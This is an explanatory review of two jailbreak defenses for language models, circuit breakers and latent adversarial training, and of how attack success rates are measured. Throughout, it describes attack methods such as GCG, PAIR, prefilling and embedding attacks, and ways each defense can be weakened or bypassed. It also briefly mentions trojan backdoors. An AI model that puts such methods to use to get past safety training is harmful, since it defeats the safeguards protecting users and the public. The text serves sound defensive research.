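# Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training under automated and human attack

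## What a jailbreak is and how resistance is measured

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as malware or election disinformation. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its release, and developers have kept updating their models to resist them.

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, two defenses from mid-2024, change the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, whereas ordinary safety training only rewards the right kind of answer. Their developers reported that automated jailbreaks, which a program searches for, almost always failed against them. In August 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) reported that professional red-teamers, people invited to make a model misbehave in order to find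 its weaknesses, got harmful answers to more than half of the test requests by talking to the defended models. Both findings can be true, because a success rate depends on who attacks, how often, with what access, and who decides what counts as success.

### Why a model that refuses can still answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous corpus, then train it to follow instructions. After that, they use human or automated ratings to train it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training does not remove what the model learned earlier. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach the harmful states inside the model, and they propose a new kind of defense for this reason.

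*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of how attackers get past safety training. It proposes two failure modes. The first is competing objectives. Training teaches the model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt on which refusing would conflict strongly with the first two. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it.

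Wei and colleagues built attacks on both ideas and tried them on the leading models of early 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96 percent of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming. When they reversed the instructions in one of the attacks, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, which is decent evidence that the attack had worked because of the conflict between instructions rather than the strangeness of the prompt. They argue that bigger models won't fix this, since the conflict lies in what training optimizes, and a more capable model may pick up more skills that safety training never covered.

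Mismatched generalization remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the specific reasons for these failures are still not sufficiently understood. But researchers continue to use the hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from it and conjectures that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

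Understanding where the newer defenses act requires some knowledge of how a language model produces text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its representation, or its vector of activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final representation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token the model writes therefore influences the ones that follow.

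### What goes into an attack success rate

Researchers usually report resistance as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests in a test set, called behaviors, for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful.

Zou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both took their behaviors from HarmBench, a public test set with its own scoring pipeline. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the rate for a behavior *y*, an attack *g* and a target model *f* as

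ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *x*₁ to *x*_N are the inputs that the attack produces and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With one input per behavior, the average over the test set is simply the fraction of behaviors that the attack broke.

HarmBench contains 510 behaviors, 400 of them text only. Two hundred are standard behaviors, each a single self-contained request. Another hundred are contextual, meaning that the request refers to background material supplied with it. In one, the material is a voter's profile and the request is for an email persuading her of a false claim about ballot-stuffing. Contextual behaviors are closer to what a real wrongdoer might want from a model, because a search engine is little help with them. One member of the team searched Google for answers to 20 contextual requests and found none, but found answers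 to half of the requests from an older test set. The check was small, though the difference was large. Models also complied considerably more often with contextual requests than with standard ones.

The remaining text behaviors ask for copyrighted material, and the two later studies left them out. Mazeika and colleagues also reserve a validation set for tuning methods and forbid tuning on the rest. That leaves 240 behaviors for testing, 160 standard and 80 contextual, so one behavior changes the rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

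The number of tries matters more than one might expect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that "attack success rate" is a misleading name, because the figure counts goals that an attacker reached, however many attacks that took. If one try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability

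1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try, it has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One published comparison sampled 392 answers per request for one attack and a single answer per request for its rival. The first attack scored 89 percent and the second 31 percent, and the study concluded that the first was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without disguising them, 50 times each at a very random setting. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer passed the judge. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues attribute some of the 83 percent to poorly chosen requests, a few of which asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps.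 Even so, anyone who reports the best of many tries should show that the attack beats repeating the undisguised request.

HarmBench removes part of this problem by having the model always give its most likely continuation and by fixing the answer length at 512 tokens. With the keyword judges used in earlier work, length alone could shift the rate by up to 30 percent. Testers can still count tries in other ways. For instance, Li and colleagues also report an ensemble rate, which counts a behavior as broken if any of six automated attacks broke it.

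HarmBench uses a language model, a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned by Mazeika and colleagues, to judge whether an attack succeeded. An answer counts as a success if it makes a real attempt at the behavior, so malware with bugs counts, but a vague answer or a discussion of the topic doesn't. On a validation set of about 600 answers, the judge agreed with human labels 93.2 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the older method of searching for refusal phrases.

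*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. Four judge models, including HarmBench's, did on average only slightly better than chance against more than 6,600 human labels. The sample was hard to judge because it left out plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The auditors had people label only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless. The audit does show that many answers scored as jailbreaks aren't harmful, and that published success rates are often too high, especially for attacks that sample thousands of answers and stop at the first one flagged. It covered no defended models, but it warns that circuit breakers may make judging even harder, since a model with that defense tends to break into incoherent text when it begins a harmful answer.

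Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of judge error in one line. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. When a defense is strong, failures misread as successes make up most of the reported rate. If the true rate is 2 percent and the judge correctly identifies 95 percent of successes but misreads 5 percent of failures, the reported rate is 6.8 percent, of which 4.9 points are misread failures. Single-digit results therefore need a human check, and both Zou and colleagues and Li and colleagues did one.

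### Automated attacks and the access they need

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and activations and can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if part of the input changed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. There are also levels of access in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see the model's probabilities for each token from those who see only the finished text. Li and colleagues add that attackers have less access through a chat window than through an API, a programming interface that sometimes lets users edit the model's earlier replies.

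The best-known white-box attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). It appends a string of tokens to the harmful request and uses gradients to repeatedly change that string, raising the probability that the answer opens with agreement. AutoPrompt is an older, similar method that chooses its changes differently. The search is slow. Nasr and colleagues describe GCG as making 512 queries at each of 500 steps to find a 20-token suffix, and Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for one request to a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the 240 test behaviors take about 80 hours.

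PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses black-box access and a second language model, which repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer start with jailbreak templates written by people, then repeatedly vary the text and keep the most successful variants. Li and colleagues class both as black-box.

Two further attacks need access that a chat user lacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. The model continues from those words and can have trouble switching to a refusal. This attack is possible with any open-weight model, and some commercial APIs have also allowed it. An embedding attack requires white-box access because it directly adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the input, rather than its words. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong threat but include it, along with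 an attack on the model's deeper representations, as a stand-in for the worst case.

Nearly all the tests in this family that researchers ran in 2024 were single-turn, meaning that the attack arrives in one message rather than being spread over a conversation, as in a multi-turn attack. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations in an easily missed sentence near the end of their paper.

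### People, adaptive attacks and the image-classifier precedent

Human red-teaming is more expensive than automated attacks. Li and colleagues say that its prohibitive cost keeps it rare at any scale outside industry, and Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench partly because manual testing cannot cover the range of possible requests. Human results are also harder to reproduce. Red-teamers vary in skill, so a second team would get a different result, whereas anyone with the hardware can rerun GCG on the same 240 behaviors with the same settings.

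A reproducible attack can still be weak. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models that do the rewriting or scoring in some attacks with the open model Mixtral 8x7B, and they concede that this can make the attacks less effective. A low success rate for PAIR under HarmBench is therefore partly due to the use of Mixtral. A human attacker, meanwhile, can notice how a particular model fails and change approach halfway through.

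A defense's threat model sets out which attacker it ought to withstand, by stating what that attacker is assumed to know, see and be able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, says a threat model should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. Threat models for image classifiers can be very exact. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of a defense claimed to resist white-box, gradient-based attacks that change the image by less than a stated mathematical distance. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because the attacker may send any text.

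An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defense being tested. Wei and colleagues use the term in a weaker sense, for an attack in which the attacker reads each answer before choosing the next prompt. PAIR is adaptive only in the weaker sense, because it bases new prompts on earlier replies but nobody tuned it against circuit breakers.

The stronger sense matters because a defense can do well on the attacks its developers chose and still fail against the first one that takes its design into account. This happened with image classifiers, which are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong label. Researchers published many defenses against these inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven of them and argued that slowing an attack from one second to ten adds no robustness.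 Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at the top conferences.

Mazeika and colleagues knew this history and agree that adaptive attacks are vital, but they think robustness is hard to establish mainly for filters and other safeguards around a model. For defenses inside the model, they write, a "pre-existing battery of attacks" can establish robustness more easily. This assumption applies to circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which both work inside the model. HarmBench's own results already gave some reason to doubt it. Training a model against GCG cut that attack's success rate to 5.9 percent, from 31.8 percent for the comparable Llama 2 model, but helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR.

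Nasr and colleagues note that algorithms that needed little compute broke image defenses far more reliably than any person could, so an automated test was at least close to the strongest test available. Expert humans routinely beat the algorithms at attacking language models, which makes a fixed battery of tests look even weaker there.

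## How circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work

Before mid-2024, a common way to harden a model against jailbreaks was to generate attack prompts and train the model to refuse them, as Mazeika and colleagues did with GCG. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training instead act on the representations behind harmful text, and they don't need attack prompts as training data. The theory is that even very different jailbreaks have to produce similar representations to work.

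### Representation rerouting, step by step

The main circuit-breaker method is representation rerouting (RR), which Zou and colleagues designed as a backup to refusal. The model should still refuse harmful requests, but if an attack gets past the refusal, the model should become incoherent once it starts on the harmful answer.

RR comes from representation engineering, a line of research that tries to find concepts in a model's activations and use them to control the model. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced the training scheme that RR adapts. It also cautions that a method that can read a concept from the representations may not be effective for controlling it.

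The closest predecessor of RR is a method for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes how to make a model forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with two losses, one that changes its activations on hazardous text and one that keeps its activations on ordinary text in place. In the later form of the method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the first loss pushes the activations toward one fixed random vector. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes this vector as *c***u**, where **u** is a random unit vector and *c* is a constant.

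RR keeps the two losses but changes the first. Training starts with two copies of the same model. Zou and colleagues freeze one copy so they can look up how the original model represents a text. They add low-rank adapters (LoRA) to the other copy and train only these small matrices, which sit alongside its existing weights. The adapters have no effect at the start, so the two copies represent every text identically.

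The method also needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They discarded any example whose wording overlapped too much with HarmBench's standard behaviors, to avoid training the model on its test material. The retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should not change. It includes ordinary instructional conversations from the UltraChat dataset and XSTest, a dataset for detecting models that refuse too readily.

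At each step, the training program takes a batch from each set and runs it through both copies. Call the original model's representation of a token **h** and the adapted model's representation of the same token **h′**. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(**h**, **h′**)), where cos(**h**, **h′**) = **h** · **h′** / (‖**h**‖ ‖**h′**‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training therefore lowers the loss by turning **h′** away from **h** until the two are orthogonal, where the loss reaches zero.

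Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the original vector is (1, 0). If the adapted model produces (0.8, 0.6), the cosine and the loss are both 0.8. If it produces (0, 1), the vectors are orthogonal and the loss is 0. If it produces (−1, 0), the cosine is −1, but ReLU makes the loss 0, so pushing the vector past a right angle does not reduce the loss further.

The loss does not depend on the vector's length, so the adapted model would get the same loss of 0.8 for (8, 6) as for (0.8, 0.6). The loss also barely restricts the new direction. In two dimensions, only two directions are orthogonal to (1, 0), but a representation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the vectors orthogonal to any given one fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. RMU, by contrast, pushes the representations of all hazardous texts toward the same vector.

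On harmless text, the retain loss is the straight-line distance between the two representations:

L_r = ‖**h** − **h′**‖₂

This loss penalizes any change at all, including a change of length. The full loss is a weighted sum,

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r

and the weights depend on the current step *t*, the total number of steps *T* and a constant α:

c_s = α(1 − *t*/2*T*), c_r = α*t*/2*T*

At *t* = 0 the weights are α for rerouting and 0 for retention. Halfway through they are 3α/4 and α/4, and at *t* = *T* both are α/2. They always add up to α, and the retention weight never exceeds the rerouting weight. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10, so the weights start at 10 and 0, are 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. If the rerouting loss were 0.8 and the retain loss 0.5 halfway through, the total loss would be 7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 7.25.

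Training can start with no weight on retention because the two copies of the model are identical at that point, so the retain loss is zero, while the rerouting loss is at its maximum of 1. The retain loss rises above zero only after rerouting has started to change the model. Zou and colleagues describe the schedule as a way of balancing the two aims.

Zou and colleagues compute the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of the model's 32, and put adapters in layers 0 through 20. Training takes 150 steps with 16 examples per batch, or about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The adapters leave the layers above 20 unchanged, but those layers now receive vectors unlike any they received in training, which is probably why a model with circuit breakers tends to produce nonsense rather than a polite refusal. They mention that one could instead steer the representations toward a refusal,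 or toward the token that ends the answer, but they left this to later work.

### Why the harmful answers stay and the requests go

Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, which complicates the training data. If the model is given a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the request alone may put it into a refusing state. Training would then reroute representations that a successful jailbreak never produces. Zou and colleagues needed text that triggered the internal processes that produce harmful output, so they added examples that contained the harmful answer without the request. The model then processes the answer roughly as it would after an attack had bypassed the refusal.

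The change seems to have worked, since adding these examples lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. Zou and colleagues didn't try it on Mistral-7B, the other model they defended, because that model has no trained refusal mechanism.

They also added refusals to Llama-3's retain set so that rerouting would not weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Without the refusals, attacks succeeded even less often, but the model became less capable.

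The choice of loss involved a similar trade-off. Training with the RMU loss failed to converge on Llama-3. It converged on Mistral, where attacks succeeded less often than with the cosine loss (2.8 percent against 7.0), but the model scored worse as a conversational assistant. A random vector chosen anew at each step worked on both models, as long as all its entries were positive. Zou and colleagues chose the cosine loss because it was the most stable and best balanced robustness and capability.

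To check whether rerouting worked as intended, the researchers gave the models answers prefilled with the start of instructions for making a drug or a bomb, then compared the representations with and without circuit breakers. In Llama-3, the cosine similarity barely changed at layer 5, which is below the layers where the loss applies. From layer 10 on, it changed dramatically while the model was still reading the prefilled words. The representation vectors also often became much longer, which the rerouting loss neither encourages nor prevents because cosine similarity ignores length.

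The break doesn't always come so early. When Zou and colleagues disguised a key word in the prefilled answer, Mistral's representations changed only after the model had started writing. They call this a common pattern under attack, and say the nonsense starts before the model reveals anything useful. They looked at only a few prompts this way, so the analysis shows that the mechanism can work as designed, but not how reliably.

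### Training on attack prompts

Latent adversarial training is a form of adversarial training, an older method in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to behave well despite the attack. Mazeika and colleagues' version for jailbreaks, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), attacks the model with text prompts generated by GCG. Its main difficulty is that GCG is slow, and each attack prompt becomes outdated as soon as training changes the model.

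R2D2 avoids this problem by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, the program draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the result. The improved prompts go back into the pool, so the next search continues from where the last one stopped. Over 500 training steps, the program draws from each slot in the pool about 22 times on average. Every 50 steps, it resets 20 percent of the prompts to keep the pool varied.

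Each prompt *x* in the pool has a target, the harmful opening that GCG is trying to elicit. R2D2 uses the target in an "away" loss and a fixed refusal in a "toward" loss:

L_away = −log(1 − *P*(target | *x*))

L_toward = −log *P*(refusal | *x*)

The away loss falls as the harmful opening becomes less likely, and the toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Even with the pool, training a 7-billion-parameter model took 16 hours on eight high-end processors.

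Because the results against unrelated attacks were weaker, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack. This is expensive, and it only helps with attacks that someone has already invented. In image classifiers, such training can also backfire. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found that most models trained to withstand small changes to the pixels became less robust to 18 other kinds of attack.

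### Attacking the activations instead of the text

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the prompt to the activations. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a program can't change a word slightly and see whether the harmful answer becomes more likely, and GCG has to propose and test many replacements. Activations are continuous numbers, so the attack can use gradients to adjust each one directly, which takes far less computation.

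*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) describes the model as two functions. The function *f* turns the prompt *x* into activations at some layer, and *g* turns those activations into probabilities for the answer. Normally the model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). During LAT, an adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations, so the model computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ). The adversary is an optimization procedure, so nobody has to write a prompt for it.

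Training alternates between two problems. In the inner problem, the adversary holds the model's weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer *ỹ* most likely:

δ\* = argmin *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

In the outer problem, training holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the harmless answer *y*, a refusal, in spite of it:

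min over θ of Σ *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ\*), *y*)

*L* is a loss that is small when the model is likely to give the stated answer. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues build it from the same toward and away terms as R2D2. The adversary minimizes

−log *P*(*ỹ*) − log(1 − *P*(*y*))

and the model minimizes the same expression with the two answers swapped.

Suppose for simplicity that each answer is a single token. The model gives the refusal a probability of 0.90 and the harmful answer 0.05, so the adversary's loss is about 5.30, using natural logarithms. The adversary finds a perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.60, which cuts its loss to 0.73. Under this perturbation, the model's loss is 2.53. Training then adjusts the weights, and if the probabilities return to 0.90 and 0.05 under the same perturbation, the model's loss falls to 0.16. The adversary looks for new perturbations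 against the updated model, and the process repeats.

The limit ε matters because a large enough perturbation could make any model produce anything. The adversary stays within it by using projected gradient descent. It takes a step in the direction that lowers its loss, then checks the perturbation's length. If the perturbation is too long, the adversary shrinks it to the permitted length without changing its direction. For example, if the limit is 1 and the perturbation is (3, 4), its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the adversary divides it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so the adversary leaves it unchanged.

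Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing several layers than by perturbing one. In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit at each layer, and optimizes the four perturbations together. It also perturbs the input embeddings, which other researchers had already done without LAT. The adversary perturbs only the prompt tokens, not the answer tokens, because it and the model are optimized toward different answers.

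The training data consists of triples of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, with each part written by a different language model. As in RR, a further loss on harmless text limits side effects, and the adversary is not applied to that text. For Llama 2, this was the ordinary training loss on UltraChat. For Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues penalized any departure from the original model's token probabilities, which they found preserved the model's abilities better. RR's retain loss is similar but compares internal representations instead of output probabilities.

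Latent adversarial training uses the adversary only during training and changes only the model's weights, so the trained model needs no extra computation to answer a question. RR has the same advantage.

LAT requires much less computation than R2D2, but the size of the difference depends on how it is measured. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that R2D2 needs 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while their combination of LAT with embedding perturbations needs nine times as many, a difference of more than 700-fold. This estimate ignores how much of the work can run in parallel. The measured difference in processor hours was about 36-fold.

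### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

The method described so far is targeted LAT, because the adversary aims at a specific harmful answer. Casper and colleagues had earlier studied an untargeted version, in which the adversary only tries to drive the model away from the right answer:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*)

The perturbation now maximizes the same loss that training minimizes, on the same answer, so no one has to supply an example of bad behavior. Casper and colleagues wanted this because they were targeting failures that developers don't know about. Some of their experiments used trojans, which are hidden triggers planted during training to cause a chosen misbehavior. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write training prompts that contain it, but a perturbation inside the model may cause the same misbehavior without the trigger.

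Developers defending against jailbreaks know what behavior they want to prevent, but not which prompts will cause it. Targeted LAT uses that knowledge by training the model against an adversary that pushes it toward compliance. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on Llama-3. Untargeted LAT did less damage to the model's general performance and was about as robust, or slightly less so, against most attacks, but it did much worse against prefilling and GCG. A likely reason is that the untargeted adversary can succeed by turning the refusal into gibberish. Prefilling and GCG both push the model toward compliance, and only the targeted adversary trains the model to resist that.

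Neither version is easy to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size affected their results. They tested no models with more than 10 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues found that, with some settings, LAT made a language model more susceptible to a trojan they were trying to remove.

It is also unclear what LAT does to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped it would remove the internal mechanisms behind harmful answers, and they say their results support this hypothesis but don't confirm it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined a version of Llama 2 7B trained with untargeted LAT and found that the difference between harmful and harmless requests had become concentrated in two directions. As a result, an attacker who could compute the main direction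 from the model's own activations and delete it could disable refusal more easily. So at least in this one model, LAT reorganized refusal without removing the harmful capability.

### The case for generalization and the premise it needs

Zou and colleagues call circuit breakers attack-agnostic because "the representation used to generate a harmful output is independent of any attack" that might elicit it. They reason that there are endless ways to ask for malware, but every successful answer has to contain malware. Each token of the answer passes through the layers where RR acts, so an attack succeeds only if the harmful process continues through the whole answer without RR interrupting it.

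If this is right, developers have an easier task because they don't have to anticipate every kind of input, but they still have to cover the kinds of output they want to prevent. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Every model was robust in its own category, but its robustness in the others depended largely on how similar they were to its own. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

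The label "attack-agnostic" is slightly overstated in another respect. RR's training data contains no jailbreaks, but Zou and colleagues chose the training settings by checking results on a fixed collection of attack prompts for HarmBench's validation behaviors. Known attacks therefore had some influence on the final model, though much less than in R2D2.

The bigger question is whether a harmful answer really has the same representation whatever comes before it. The attack-agnostic argument needs this premise: the model must represent the same harmful text alike in every context. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, use a notation that makes the premise easy to see. They write the representation of an answer *r* to a prompt *p*, in model *M* at layer ℓ, as

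*R*(*p*, *r*, *M*, ℓ) = *M*^(ℓ)(*p* ∘ *r*)[*T*_r]

Here *p* ∘ *r* is the prompt and answer joined into one text, and *T*_r picks out the positions of the answer's tokens. The model also reads the prompt, so the answer's representation depends on it. RR trains the model on particular pairs of *p* and *r*, so it protects against the same answer after a new prompt *p′* only if *R*(*p′*, *r*, *M*, ℓ) is close enough to *R*(*p*, *r*, *M*, ℓ) for the rerouting to carry over.

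The premise is therefore not literally true, but the defense only needs it to be approximately true. In the two-dimensional example, the original model represented a harmful token as (1, 0), and training rerouted it. If a new context changes the original vector to (0.95, 0.31), the direction is nearly the same, so the rerouting will probably still work. It probably won't work if the context moves the vector in among the representations of harmless conversation, because the retain loss has trained the model to keep those unchanged.

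The approximate version should hold fairly often, because instructions for making a bomb are about bombs whoever asks for them, and a model has to represent the subject to write the next sentence. The examples without requests should help too, since they train the model to break off a harmful answer even when no harmful request precedes it. But deleting the request tests only one unfamiliar context, an empty one, and Bullwinkel and colleagues later found that models represent the same answer quite differently after a long conversation.

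RR may also depend on the request more than its rationale suggests. When the circuit-breaker set contained both user and assistant text, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both, because they found that this improved robustness. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model's reaction to an openly harmful request. An attacker who never states the harmful goal would not trigger that part of the protection.

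Developers wouldn't want the premise to hold perfectly, either. Some text is harmful in one setting and harmless in another. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of encryption code, which a programmer might want for security software and a criminal for ransomware. If the model represented that code identically in both cases, a circuit breaker could not stop the criminal without also stopping the programmer. They tried to keep such requests out of HarmBench, which is reasonable because it's hard to say whether a model should refuse them. As a result, a model can do well on the benchmark without distinguishing between such uses.

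LAT relies on a related assumption about the prompt. The adversary starts from the representation of a plain harmful request and searches within a distance ε of it, in the hope that a real jailbreak changes the model's internal state in roughly the same way as one of these perturbations. Casper and colleagues argue that this match is easier to achieve inside the model than in text, because the inner layers hold a more compressed and abstract version of the input. They add that some perturbed states could never arise from real text, which they regard as an advantage because the adversary can find failures that a search over prompts would miss.

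Still, a jailbreak usually contains many more tokens than the plain request, and perturbing the request's tokens cannot add any, so LAT has to teach the model something more general than resistance to the perturbations used in training. A larger ε would cover more states, but it would also train the model on more states that never occur. Sheshadri and colleagues had to set the limit by trial and error.

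Casper and colleagues found some transfer to attacks that they hadn't trained on, though the amount varied. They measured how much LAT and ordinary adversarial training each improved the trade-off between performance on normal data and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. LAT's improvement was 68 percent greater for image classifiers facing the 18 other kinds of attack, and 1.1 percent greater for a text classifier facing attacks that people had written by hand.

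## The developers' tests against automated attacks

The two defenses generalize to the extent that they withstand attacks absent from their training. Zou and colleagues applied representation rerouting to two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and attacked each model with and without it. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG. They also tested Cygnet, Gray Swan AI's closed version of Llama-3-8B, which combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations.

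### Ten settings, four defended models

The harmful requests came from HarmBench. HarmBench's judge model scored the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand.

In one of the ten settings, the model receives the harmful request without any attack. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are the attacks described earlier, and TAP-Transfer is a relative of PAIR that reuses prompts found against a different model. The "manual" attack puts each request into jailbreak templates that people had already shared online, so it didn't involve people conversing with these models. The multilingual attack translates the requests into six languages, including Italian and Guarani, and translates the answers back.

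The other three attacks require more access to the model than a chat window gives. They are prefilling, the embedding attack and the RepE attack, which adds a vector to the activations in the model's middle layers to push it toward complying.

Zou and colleagues report these success rates, in percent:

| Setting | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with RR | Cygnet | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
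| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Manual | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
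| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| RepE | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

Rerouting cut the average attack success rate by 90 percent on Llama-3 and 87 percent on Mistral, a large reduction for twenty minutes of training. The comparison with R2D2 is probably the best evidence for the theory behind rerouting. R2D2 resists GCG, the attack it was trained against, better than the rerouted Mistral does, but PAIR still succeeded against it on 59.9 percent of the requests and prefilling on 46.9 percent. The rerouted model did far better against both without any attack prompts in its training data, so its protection carries over to attacks it wasn't trained on.

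The averages are harder to interpret because prefilling, the embedding attack and the RepE attack contribute two thirds of the undefended Llama-3's total, and an ordinary user of a hosted model can rarely mount any of them. Without those three and the undisguised request, the average over the remaining six attacks falls from about 19 percent to under 3. That is still a large improvement, but automated text attacks already had some trouble breaking the undefended model.

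Before rerouting, the manual templates succeeded against Llama-3 only 8.3 percent of the time and AutoDAN 3.7 percent, both less often than the undisguised request, which succeeded 12.4 percent of the time. The rerouted model's zeros against those two attacks are therefore weak evidence that rerouting works. The zero for AutoDAN on Mistral is much stronger evidence, because the attack succeeded 93.4 percent of the time before rerouting.

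Two earlier studies had found that requests in languages with little training data got past safety training more easily. The undefended Llama-3 showed the opposite pattern here, giving harmful answers to 25.7 percent of requests in Mandarin and Italian but only 10.4 percent in Zulu and Guarani. Zou and colleagues don't explain this, but an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to write much of use in Zulu, harmful or otherwise. The rerouted Llama-3's rate stayed between 2.9 and 5.0 percent in all six languages.

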